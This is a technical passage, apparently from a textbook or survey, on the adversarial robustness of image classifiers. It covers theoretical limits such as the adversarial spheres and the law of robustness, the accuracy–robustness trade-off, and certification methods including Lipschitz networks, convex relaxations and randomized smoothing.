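Both problems go away if we apply the inequality to a different score. Let $g(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the network's boundary, counted as positive in class 1 and negative in class −1. This score gives the same decisions as $f$ and satisfies (A) with $\tau = \gamma = 1$. The 2015 paper doesn't take this step, but for equally common classes its proof then gives

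$$\rho_{\text{adv}}(f) = \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}_1[g(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{-1}[g(x)]\big) + 2R(f)\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is again the average distance from the mislabelled inputs to the boundary. Now pair each input of one class with an input of the other. Since $g$ changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, its values within a pair differ by no more than the distance between the two inputs. If $W$ is the average distance under the best possible pairing, then

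$$\rho_{\text{adv}}(f) \le \tfrac12 W + 2R(f)\,\delta.$$

$W$ is the transport distance, or Wasserstein distance, between the classes. It is never smaller than the distance between the class means, which is the upper bound on the same term for linear classifiers. A flexible family may therefore allow more robustness than a linear one, in the sense that its upper bound can be higher, but a given classifier in the family need not come close to that bound.

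By the 2015 measurements, an error-free linear classifier can't have an average robustness above about 0.14 on the digits or 0.06 on the photographs. $W$ is at least κ, the average distance to the nearest training image of the other class, so the upper limit for arbitrary error-free classifiers is at least about 0.36 on the digits and 0.20 on the photographs. A classifier that gives each input the label of the closest training image reaches κ/2 on the training set, because any perturbation shorter than half the distance to the nearest opposite image leaves an image of the right class closest.

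The 2015 paper calls a classifier non-robust if its robustness is much smaller than κ. No limit that covers all error-free classifiers can show that a classifier is non-robust in this sense on a training set, because the nearest-neighbour classifier makes no errors there and its robustness reaches half of κ. If a trained network is fragile, the explanation must involve the kind of network, the way it learned, or the requirement that it also work on new images.

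### Does more flexibility make a network more robust?

Fawzi and colleagues argue that classifiers are unstable because they are not flexible enough for the task. Their experiments with support vector machines gave mixed evidence, since the more flexible ones were more robust on digits but hardly more robust on photographs. They also trained convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image, on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. They built networks with one, two and three hidden layers, adding each new layer on top of the previous network and keeping the earlier layers fixed. They stopped training early where necessary so that all three networks had an error of about 35%.

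Robustness rose considerably from one layer to two and barely from two to three. Adding filters to the one-layer network had almost no effect. On ImageNet, two much deeper networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, were equally fragile. The average perturbation that fooled each of them was 0.3% of the image's norm. Adding filters also makes a network more flexible, so these results favour depth over flexibility in general as the explanation for the added robustness, but only up to a point. The paper acknowledges that none of the networks was robust in absolute terms.

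Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) measured several larger networks in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. The table gives the perturbation size, as a share of image length, enough to fool each network on a quarter of the images. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Task | Network | Error | Perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | LeNet (2 layers) | 11% | 0.39% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
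| SVHN | ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 5.5% | 0.023% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.020% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.20% |

On the house numbers, the bigger networks are more robust but also make fewer errors, so we can't separate the effect of size from that of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the more accurate of the two ordinarily trained networks is slightly less robust. In the last two rows, which matter most for the flexibility hypothesis, adversarial training made a Wide ResNet ten times as robust, a larger difference than any between architectures in the table. A lack of more robust networks in the family therefore can't explain why the ordinarily trained Wide ResNet is fragile. But adversarial training also quadrupled the error rate, so the comparison doesn't show that the family contains a network that is both robust and accurate.

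### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) ran a cleaner test on a synthetic task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also cited as *Adversarial Spheres*. They took points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and trained networks to tell which sphere a point came from.

Some flexibility is clearly necessary here. Both classes have their mean at the centre, so a linear classifier does little better than guessing. The quadratic classifiers of the 2015 theorem fail as well, because without a constant term they always put $x$ and $1.3x$ in the same class. Adding the constant is enough. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of squared units, whose score, after a rotation of the input into coordinates $z_i$, is

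$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2 - 1.$$

The boundary is an ellipsoid, and the network makes no errors exactly when every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. After the network was trained on a stream of 50 million fresh points, all 500 coefficients were in that range. When the training set was limited to one million points, the network still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of the coefficients were outside the range (325 of the 500 according to the paper's text, 394 according to a figure).

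Errors can be rare even when most of the coefficients are out of range, because a random point spreads its length over all 500 directions and its score therefore depends on something close to the average coefficient. Suppose the coefficients scatter around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3. About half are out of range, but by the normal approximation that Gilmer and colleagues use, the network mislabels only about nine inner-sphere points in $10^{19}$. An attacker can still cause an error by moving the point towards directions whose coefficients are too large.

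These errors are hard to attribute to a lack of flexibility. The network only has to learn a radius between 1 and 1.3. A classifier with a single coefficient shared by all directions would need to get just one number roughly right, but this network has about 500,000 parameters, and many settings of them classify almost every point correctly while still getting some wrong. Gilmer and colleagues also started the network at a perfect solution and continued training. After 1,000 steps the attack found errors again, because training lowered the average loss while making the worst case worse.

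They also trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. It too made no errors on 20 million test points, but an attack restricted to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. That is very close in this space, where the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that this has to happen to any classifier with errors. If a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

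$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the dimension. The errors are farthest away on average when they form a single cap around one pole, and in high dimensions even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, where nearly all the other points are. For $n = 500$ and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.10. Raising it to 0.41 would require an error rate of about $10^{-20}$. They compared this limit with the quadratic network, the ReLU network and an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million parameters, and all three came close to it. Once the error rate was fixed, the architecture made little difference.

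The theorem concerns the distance to perturbed points that still belong to their class but that the classifier gets wrong, which differs from the robust radius. A perfect classifier with its boundary halfway between the spheres has a robust radius of 0.15 everywhere, which is less than 0.18, but the shortest perturbation that changes its prediction moves the point off its sphere into the gap between the classes.

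*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds a robust classifier for this task in another way, using distances between examples. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are about $\sqrt2$, or 1.41, apart. Two points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, and a point on each about 1.64. If we link every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41, the inner points form one cluster and the outer points stay isolated. The paper turns this graph into features that barely change under small perturbations, while standard networks are extremely difficult to train robustly on the same data. So a robust classifier exists for the spheres, but ordinary training with limited data tends to miss it.

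### Do robust networks have to be large?

The best theoretical support for some version of the flexibility hypothesis comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They consider models with $p$ parameters that fit $n$ noisy training examples with $d$ features each. If a model fits the labels better than the noise level allows, meaning that its average squared error is at most $\sigma^2 - \varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant satisfies

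$$L \;\ge\; \widetilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right).$$

The symbol $\widetilde\Omega$ means the bound omits constants and logarithmic factors. With about as many parameters as examples, $L$ must grow like $\sqrt d$. To keep $L$ constant, the model needs about $nd$ parameters, $d$ times as many as it needs just to fit the data.

The proof's main assumption about the data is isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most of the distribution. If the labels are random signs, such a function is unlikely to be near 1 on one half of the examples and near −1 on the other. The chance that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters behaves roughly like $e^p$ distinct functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most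 about $e^{p - nd/L^2}$. This is tiny unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

This lower bound on the Lipschitz constant does not imply an upper bound on the robust radius, because a function can be steep far from any input. The law does limit the simplest kind of certificate, which divides the score by the global Lipschitz constant $L$. If scores lie between −1 and 1, this certificate can't exceed $1/L$, so it must be small for a small model that fits noisy labels, whatever the true radius.

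Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with other researchers' MNIST experiments, though they call the comparison highly speculative. There, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the law requires one to ten million parameters if the digits effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions instead of 784. This range roughly matches the experiments, and is much closer than the classical rule of one parameter per equation. But the experiments measured robustness to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations on new images, while the law concerns Euclidean Lipschitz constants and training error.

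For ImageNet, they estimated that robust networks would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when robustly trained ones had 0.1 to 1 billion. This estimate depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, which they take to be about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. They also cite a study that puts it at about 40, in which case a robust network for 14 million images would need about 560 million parameters, within the range of networks at the time. We can't use the law to determine whether size was the obstacle without knowing the effective dimension.

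The noise assumption matters too. Without label noise a smooth function could fit everything, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training before the model fits the noise could avoid the law altogether. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the law with explicit constants, and in this form it requires

$$n\varepsilon^2 \ge 2^{12}\log(16/\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is now the allowed probability of failure. Since $\varepsilon$ can't exceed $\sigma^2$, a noise variance of 0.02 and a confidence of 99% call for about 76 million examples, over a thousand times the size of MNIST. Constants in such proofs are usually far from the best possible, so the law may well apply earlier, but as proved it doesn't cover the example that makes it look most convincing.

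*Four Extensions* also extends the law to other data distributions, dependent data and models with several outputs. Bubeck and Sellke had to assume that the weights aren't extremely large, which left open an earlier conjecture about two-layer networks. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses two-layer networks without that assumption. Having many parameters still doesn't guarantee robustness. The network trained on the spheres had plenty of parameters, but it learned a badly warped ellipsoid even with a million examples.

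### Limits that hold for any classifier

The limit for the spheres is one of several results that make strong assumptions about the data but none about the classifier. They all use the fact that in many high-dimensional distributions, any set containing half the probability is close to nearly all other points. For example, in a standard normal distribution in 10,000 dimensions, a typical point has length about 100. For any division of the space into two halves of equal probability, at least 95% of points are within 2 units of the half they are not in, which is about 2% of a typical point's length.

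Fawzi and colleagues, in their 2018 paper, carry this over to images by assuming that a generative model produces them. The generator $G$ turns a list $z$ of $d$ normally distributed numbers, the latent vector, into an image. If $G$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the classifier puts at most half of the images in any one class, then the share of images whose class changes under some perturbation of size at most $\eta$ is at least

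$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/2L^2}.$$

For $\eta = 2L$ this is 83%. If we scale the images to the same average length as the latent vectors, about $\sqrt d$, a smooth generator with many latent dimensions makes every classifier fragile. This holds regardless of accuracy, because the theorem's only requirement for the classifier is the condition on class sizes, which rules out the constant classifier.

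The perturbed image in this theorem is itself an output of the generator. Allowing arbitrary perturbations can only make attacks easier, but in principle not by much. Any classifier can be modified to first replace its input with the nearest image the generator can produce. The modified classifier is at least half as robust to arbitrary perturbations as the original is to perturbations that produce generator outputs.

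When the generator's smoothness bound is exact, a two-class classifier with equal classes attains the theorem's limit if its boundary is flat in the latent space. The most robust boundary is then the simplest one in terms of the factors that generate the image, although it may look very complicated in pixel space.

Szegedy and colleagues had observed that the same perturbation often fools several networks, and a second theorem explains why. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of images, the guaranteed share of images for which a single perturbation of the same size fools both is only $2\delta$ lower than for one classifier.

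Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, drop the generator and assume instead that no class is too concentrated in any small region. On a sphere in 784 dimensions, suppose a class covers half the surface evenly and a classifier gives that label to at most half the sphere. Their theorem says that at least 97% of the class is either misclassified or within 0.1 of a differently labelled point. They prove a similar theorem for the cube of all images with pixel values from 0 to 1. If $U$ is the highest density of a class, relative to a uniform spread over the cube, the share that is misclassified or has an adversarial perturbation of Euclidean size at most $\varepsilon$ is at least

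$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) give the most general version in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. They call a distribution concentrated if every set with at least half the probability is close to most points, and they show that on such a distribution no classifier with a constant error rate is robust. The proof expands the set of errors twice. If the set has 1% probability, one small expansion covers half of the distribution, and a second small expansion covers nearly all of it. For an image of 10,000 independent black or white pixels, McDiarmid's inequality (a standard concentration result) shows that if the classifier is wrong on 1% of images, an attacker can reach an error from 99% of images by changing about 300 pixels.

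This argument and the theorem for the spheres both require the classifier to make some errors. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal derive their limit by pairing nearby inputs from opposite classes, so it depends only on how close the classes are to each other and applies even to classifiers with no test error. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which extends their limit, stresses this difference.

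### Are images like that?

The cube theorem's limit probably does not carry over to deep networks. Suppose that every pixel of a class varies evenly over half of its range, which is far more variation than a digit's background has. The density $U$ is then $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels, and the theorem guarantees nothing until $\varepsilon$ reaches about $0.33\sqrt n$. For a 28-by-28 image that is 9.3, equivalent to changing every pixel by a third of its range. Under $\ell_\infty$ the guarantee is weaker still, because at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the formula gives a negative number even for a class spread over the entire cube. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not constrain classes with a very high density, and that a dataset on a low-dimensional surface has infinite density.

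Shafahi and colleagues also argue that having more pixels does not in itself make images harder to classify robustly. They replace each pixel of every MNIST digit with a two-by-two block of identical pixels, which quadruples the number of dimensions and doubles the Euclidean norm of each image. They prove that the best achievable robustness also exactly doubles, so it is unchanged relative to the norm. With ordinary training, networks become more fragile on the enlarged digits, but after adversarial training their robustness scales as the theorem predicts. Shafahi and colleagues then compared the 56-by-56 digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of features. The photographs were much easier to attack, with and without adversarial training. They suspect that photographs have a lower robustness limit because they vary in more complex ways. The data fit that explanation,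 but inadequate training could produce the same results.

Gilmer and colleagues give fairly direct evidence against concentration in MNIST digits. They took the direction in which the images vary most and imagined a classifier that is wrong on the 1% of images farthest out along it. The average distance to the nearest error for this classifier is 6.59. A convolutional network they trained had an error rate of 0.7% but an average distance of only 1.3. So a low but nonzero error rate doesn't force a classifier to be fragile on digits. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether real image distributions are concentrated.

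The generative limit carries over better because one can estimate it for a particular task. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi trained generators with 100 latent numbers and estimated their smoothness. For CIFAR-10, they predict that a perturbation with 10% of the image's norm fools any classifier on at least a quarter of the images. The adversarially trained Wide ResNet fails at 0.2%, a fiftieth of that size. For house numbers, the predicted limit is 36%, while the best network they measured fails at 1.4%. These limits concern images from an imperfect generator whose smoothness was itself estimated, so they aren't proofs about photographs. If they are accurate, networks could still become much more robust before reaching them.

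### Accuracy against robustness

Even if robust classifiers exist, they might have to be less accurate. Two simple models with normal distributions show different ways this can happen.

In the first, accuracy and robustness conflict only when data is limited, and with enough examples a classifier can have both. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) summarises a 2018 proof by Schmidt and colleagues that learning to separate two normal distributions robustly under $\ell_\infty$ can take on the order of $\sqrt d$ times as many examples as learning to separate them accurately, where $d$ is the number of features. For 3,072 features, $\sqrt d$ is about 55.

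The second example follows a 2018 model by Tsipras and colleagues, in which no amount of data helps. Suppose one feature equals the label, 1 or −1, 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features each carry a very weak signal. They are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean 0.03 in class 1 and −0.03 in class −1. Their average gives the correct class 99.9% of the time. But an adversary who can shift every feature by 0.06 can give the weak features the same distribution as in the other class. A classifier that uses only the first feature is still right 95% of the time under this attack. A classifier that is right on 99.9% of ordinary inputs must follow the weak features when the two signals disagree, so it is right at most 1.9% of the time under attack.

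Yang and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that image classes are separated. If no image is within $2\varepsilon$ of an image from another class, some classifier is perfectly accurate on those images and robust to perturbations smaller than $\varepsilon$, for the same reason that the nearest-neighbour classifier reaches κ/2. The optimal-transport limit therefore doesn't rule out such a classifier on this data, which is a good answer to the claim that the pixels themselves make robustness impossible.

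However, a finite sample can be well separated even when the underlying classes are not. In the model with 10,000 weak features, two examples from opposite classes almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the adversary can shift each feature by only 0.06. Any realistic sample would therefore look very well separated, because random points in high dimensions are far apart, yet the conflict is unavoidable. To rule out a conflict, we need to know that the classes themselves are separated, including images nobody has collected.

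The main reason to believe this about photographs is that people can label them accurately and don't seem to be fooled by tiny perturbations. But Fawzi and colleagues prove a theorem that applies to any classifier, including human vision. It implies that if a smooth generator with very many latent numbers describes natural images, some tiny perturbations fool people too, so if people really are robust, no such generator describes natural images. They note that some researchers question whether people are robust, and that the limits for their own generators, which have 100 latent numbers, are too loose to contradict human robustness anyway. The theorem also limits the size of a perturbation, not how visible it is.

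*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, similarly describes the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry, not a proof that robustness on real images is impossible. It adds that the theorem probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. That seems right to me for digits, given the gap between 1.3 and 6.59. The question is more open for photographs. No theorem here rules out a network that is both accurate and robust, but human vision is still the best evidence that one is possible.

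## How are deep networks certified, and what do linear and quadratic bounds contribute?

No theorem rules out an accurate and robust network, but to show that a particular network is robust at a particular input, we need a certificate. Most methods use a simpler function that never exceeds the network's score in a ball around the input. Wherever the simpler function is positive, the network's score is positive too, so the class can't change until the simpler function reaches zero. If that function is linear or quadratic, we can calculate the distance from the input to the nearest point where it reaches zero.

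A toy network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to compare the methods:

$$f(x)=6-\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

At the origin the score is 6. Where both sums are positive the score is $6-2x_1$, so the boundary passes through (3, 0), the nearest boundary point to the origin. The robust radius of the origin is 3 under both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$. A good certificate should come close to 3.

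### Lipschitz networks

Suppose a network's list of scores $F(x)$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input, with both changes measured by Euclidean length. The gap between the winning score $F_c$ and a rival score $F_j$ is the inner product of $F$ with a vector that has a 1 for class $c$, a −1 for class $j$ and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length $\sqrt2$, so the gap shrinks by at most $\sqrt2L$ per unit of distance, and the certified radius is

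$$\frac{F_c(x)-\max_{j\ne c}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

If $L$ is 1 and the winning score leads by 1, the certified radius is 0.71. The formula treats the gap as a linear function that falls at the steepest permitted rate. It needs only the scores at the input, which take one pass through the network.

A small valid $L$ is hard to find. Computing the exact constant of a general network is NP-hard, as Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. The product of the constants of all the layers is an upper bound that takes little compute. The constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector, and the constant of a ReLU step is 1.

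In the toy network, the first matrix stretches every vector by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and the output weights (−1, −1) have length $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2. The factor $\sqrt2$ for a pair of scores doesn't apply because there is only one score. The certificate is therefore 6/2 = 3, which is the exact radius.

The product is usually far too large, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most. Take a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, followed by one that does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged. If each of 20 layers inflates the product by a factor of two in this way, the certified radius is about a million times too small.

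An orthogonal matrix avoids the problem because it preserves the length of every vector, so no direction is stretched more than any other. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train a network with orthogonal matrices:

- Add a penalty such as $\frac{\beta}{2}\|W^TW-I\|_F^2$ to the training loss, where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero only if $W$ is orthogonal, but training rarely brings it all the way to zero, so the constant is only close to 1.
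- Compute each matrix from unrestricted numbers by a formula that always produces an orthogonal one. BRONet, the network that Lai and colleagues built, uses $W=I-2V(V^TV)^{-1}V^T$. This matrix reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of the columns of $V$ and leaves the rest alone.
- Start with orthogonal matrices and take only training steps that keep them orthogonal.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, take the last approach. At each step they multiply the current matrix by $\exp(A)$, where $A^T=-A$. The exponential of such a matrix is a rotation, so the product stays orthogonal. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but large networks train with small steps, and for small steps a few terms of the power series are accurate enough. To keep the small errors from building up, they replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training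 data.

Image networks must also combine information from neighbouring pixels, normally by convolution, and orthogonal convolutions take a lot of computation. BRONet computes them in the frequency domain with complex numbers. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one pixel in each of four directions and mixes information across channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%.

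ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but because it sets negative values to zero, its output can change less than that constant allows. LipNeXt instead takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels, which preserves the vector's length.

A small constant doesn't help much if the winning score barely leads, so training also has to reward a large lead for the correct class. Lai and colleagues found that rewarding a large lead equally on every image works badly, because a Lipschitz network is too limited to achieve one on all of them. Their loss function gradually reduces the weight of training images that already have a comfortable lead. On ImageNet, this raised the share of test images certified at radius 0.14 from 36.4% to 37.6%.

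Standard attention layers don't fit this scheme because they multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so their slope has no upper limit. Researchers have designed Lipschitz replacements, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (the attention-based architecture behind language models) with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Enclosing each ReLU between lines

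Relaxation methods can certify an existing ReLU network without any restriction on its weights. They examine how the network behaves in a ball around one input. Suppose that, within the ball, the number $z$ entering a hidden unit always lies between $l$ and $u$. If the range doesn't include zero in its interior, the ReLU is simply linear there. Otherwise it lies between two lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

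The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph over its input range. The lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1. A slope of 1 fits better if the range is mostly positive, and 0 fits better if it is mostly negative.

To certify a radius $\varepsilon$, the method then works through the network as follows:

1. Calculate the range of each unit in the first hidden layer. Its input is a linear function of the network's input, so this is easy.
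2. Use these ranges to draw the lines for the first layer, use the lines to bound the ranges in the next layer, and continue to the last hidden layer.
3. Write the score as a weighted sum of the last hidden units. To bound it from below, replace a unit that has a positive weight with its lower line and a unit that has a negative weight with its upper line.
4. Repeat the replacement one layer at a time, moving backwards, until the bound is a linear function $a^Tx+c$ of the input.
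5. Compute the minimum of this function over the ball.

The last step uses the same inequality as the robust radius of a linear classifier:

$$\min_{\|r\|_p\le\varepsilon}\; a^T(x+r)+c \;=\; a^Tx+c-\varepsilon\|a\|_q .$$

If the result is positive, no perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ changes the class. With several classes, the method bounds the gap to each other class in the same way. The ranges grow with $\varepsilon$, so one has to recompute $a$ and $c$ for every radius and find the largest certified radius by trial.

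For the toy network under $\ell_\infty$, both hidden inputs range from $-2\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$, and the upper line is $z/2+\varepsilon$. Both units have negative weights, so we replace both with their upper lines:

$$f(x)\;\ge\;6-\Big(\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{2}+\varepsilon\Big)-\Big(\tfrac{x_1-x_2}{2}+\varepsilon\Big)=6-2\varepsilon-x_1 .$$

The smallest value over the box is $6-3\varepsilon$, so the method certifies a radius of 2, compared with the true radius of 3.

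Interval bounds are cruder than linear bounds but take less computation. They pass only the smallest and largest possible values of each unit from layer to layer. In the toy network each hidden unit can reach $2\varepsilon$, so interval bounds allow the score to fall to $6-4\varepsilon$ and certify a radius of only 1.5. They don't account for $x_2$ raising one hidden unit while lowering the other. The linear bound does, which is why $x_2$ cancels out in the formula above.

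*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, by Salman and colleagues (2019), brings many such methods into one framework. Wong and Kolter (2018) use the dual of the relaxed problem, where any trial solution gives a valid lower bound. Fast-Lin, by Weng and colleagues, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN (2018) lets the slopes differ and gets better certificates.

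### Why exact verification is NP-complete

We could avoid the relaxation by considering each pattern of on and off hidden units separately, where a unit is on if its input is positive. For a fixed pattern, the network is linear, and finding the nearest boundary point that fits the pattern is a routine problem. But with 300 hidden units, there are up to $2^{300}$ patterns to check.

It is unlikely that any method can avoid this kind of growth on every network, because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose we have a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", each involving three variables, and want to know whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. This problem, 3-SAT, is a standard example of an NP-complete problem. Give each variable an input $x_i$ between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For each condition, let $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ be its three entries, where "not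 C" becomes one minus the input for C. Now consider the network

$$S(x)=\sum_{\text{conditions}}\text{ReLU}(1-t_1-t_2-t_3)+\sum_i\big(\text{ReLU}(x_i)-\text{ReLU}(2x_i-1)\big)-\tfrac12 .$$

Each term of the second sum is the distance from $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. If the puzzle has a solution, both sums are zero at that solution and the score is −½. If it has no solution, rounding every $x_i$ to 0 or 1 violates at least one condition. That condition's term and the three distances for its variables add up to at least 1, so the score is at least ½ everywhere in the box.

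The input with every $x_i=½$ has a positive score, and an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size ½ can reach every point of the box. An adversarial perturbation of that size therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A program that could quickly verify every ReLU network would also quickly solve every such puzzle. The verification problem is NP-complete, not just NP-hard, because checking a given perturbation is quick. Katz and colleagues first proved this in 2017.

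The proof concerns the hardest networks. Real ones may be easier to verify, but exact verification can still be too slow. Salman and colleagues report that Reluplex, an exact verifier, can take several hours to find the smallest perturbation for one input to a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden units. Later exact verifiers handled medium-sized networks, quickly if the networks were trained with Wong and Kolter's method and much more slowly if they had ordinary training.

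### The convex relaxation barrier

Choosing different lines can't improve the toy network's linear certificate of 2, because the upper line already touches the ReLU's graph at both ends. At the point $(\varepsilon, 0)$, each hidden unit equals $\varepsilon$, but its upper line gives a bound of $1.5\varepsilon$.

Salman and colleagues prove that every method in their framework has such a limit. At best, these methods replace each nonlinear step with the smallest convex region that contains its graph, which for a ReLU is a triangle. Switching to the dual problem doesn't help, since the best dual bound equals the best direct one. The researchers used more than 22 CPU-years to compute this optimum for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It was only slightly better than Wong and Kolter's much faster bound, so most of the gap between certificates and attacks remained.

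Much of this gap comes from the relaxation, not just from weak attacks, because a large gap remained between the certificates and an exact verifier's answers.

The barrier applies only to methods that treat each ReLU as a function of the single number entering it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it by treating a hidden unit as a function of all the inputs to its weighted sum. On the toy network this makes the certificate exact. Since $x_1$ is at most $\varepsilon$, within the box we have

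$$\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)\le\varepsilon+x_2, \qquad \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)\le\varepsilon-x_2 .$$

The two bounds add up to $2\varepsilon$, so the score is at least $6-2\varepsilon$ and the certified radius is 3. The paper reports substantially more successful verification on a standard set of networks, including with a fast version that passes bounds from layer to layer. Exact verification remains NP-hard, so no fast relaxation can be exact for every network unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution.

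### Quadratic bounds from curvature

A Lipschitz certificate assumes that the score falls at its steepest rate from the start. If the slope at the input is gentle and can't change quickly, a quadratic bound does better. Let $g$ be the length of the gradient at $x$, and suppose that the slope in any direction falls by at most $K$ per unit of distance. Then

$$f(x+r)\;\ge\; f(x)+\nabla f(x)^Tr-\tfrac K2\|r\|_2^2 .$$

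The right-hand side is the score of a quadratic classifier, and an especially simple one, because its boundary is a sphere. The centre of the sphere is $g/K$ away from $x$ in the direction of the gradient, and its radius is $\sqrt{g^2+2Kf(x)}/K$. The distance from $x$ to the sphere is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt{g^2+2Kf(x)}-g}{K}.$$

This is the calculation that gave 0.651 for the ellipse.

The slope of a ReLU jumps at zero, so no finite $K$ exists for most ReLU networks. Curvature certificates need a smooth step such as softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, whose slope changes by at most ¼ per unit. With softplus in place of ReLU, the toy network has a score of 4.61 at the origin, a gradient of length 1 there, and $K=½$. The three distances are then:

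| | Distance from the origin |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz certificate | 2.31 |
| Curvature certificate | 2.74 |
| True robust radius | 2.95 |

The certificates differ because the Lipschitz constant is still 2, twice the slope at the origin. The quadratic bound loses its advantage for inputs far from the boundary, because the slope it allows keeps growing with distance, while the actual slope never exceeds $L$.

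We can get a better bound with the Lagrange multiplier argument for quadratic classifiers, which Singla and Feizi extended to deep networks in 2020. As before, the minimum of $\|z-x\|_2^2+\mu f(z)$ over all points $z$ is a lower bound on the squared distance to the boundary. If $\mu$ is between 0 and $2/K$, the squared distance curves upwards at least as strongly as $\mu f$ can curve downwards, so the sum is convex and gradient descent finds the minimum. If the minimizing point lies on the boundary, the certificate is exact. For the softplus network, this happens at $\mu\approx3.1$, which is below the limit of 4, so the method certifies the full distance of 2.95.

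$K$ is easy to bound for a network with one hidden layer. If hidden unit $i$ has input weights $w_i$ and output weight $a_i$, then $K$ is at most a quarter of the largest eigenvalue of $\sum_i|a_i|\,w_iw_i^T$. With more layers, the bound has to combine the slopes and curvatures of every layer, and it becomes loose for the same reason that a product of Lipschitz constants does. Curvature certificates therefore work best for shallow networks.

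### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no bounds on the weights because it certifies a smoothed classifier built from a base classifier, which is usually a network. For an input $x$, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier assigns most often to $x$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible certificate for the smoothed classifier.

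Suppose there are two classes, and the base classifier assigns class A to a share $p > 1/2$ of noisy copies of $x$. An adversary moves the input by $\delta$. Since we know only $p$ about the base classifier, we need the smallest share of noisy copies of $x+\delta$ that it could assign to class A.

Compare how likely the noise is to produce a given point $z$ from each of the two inputs. The ratio of the densities is

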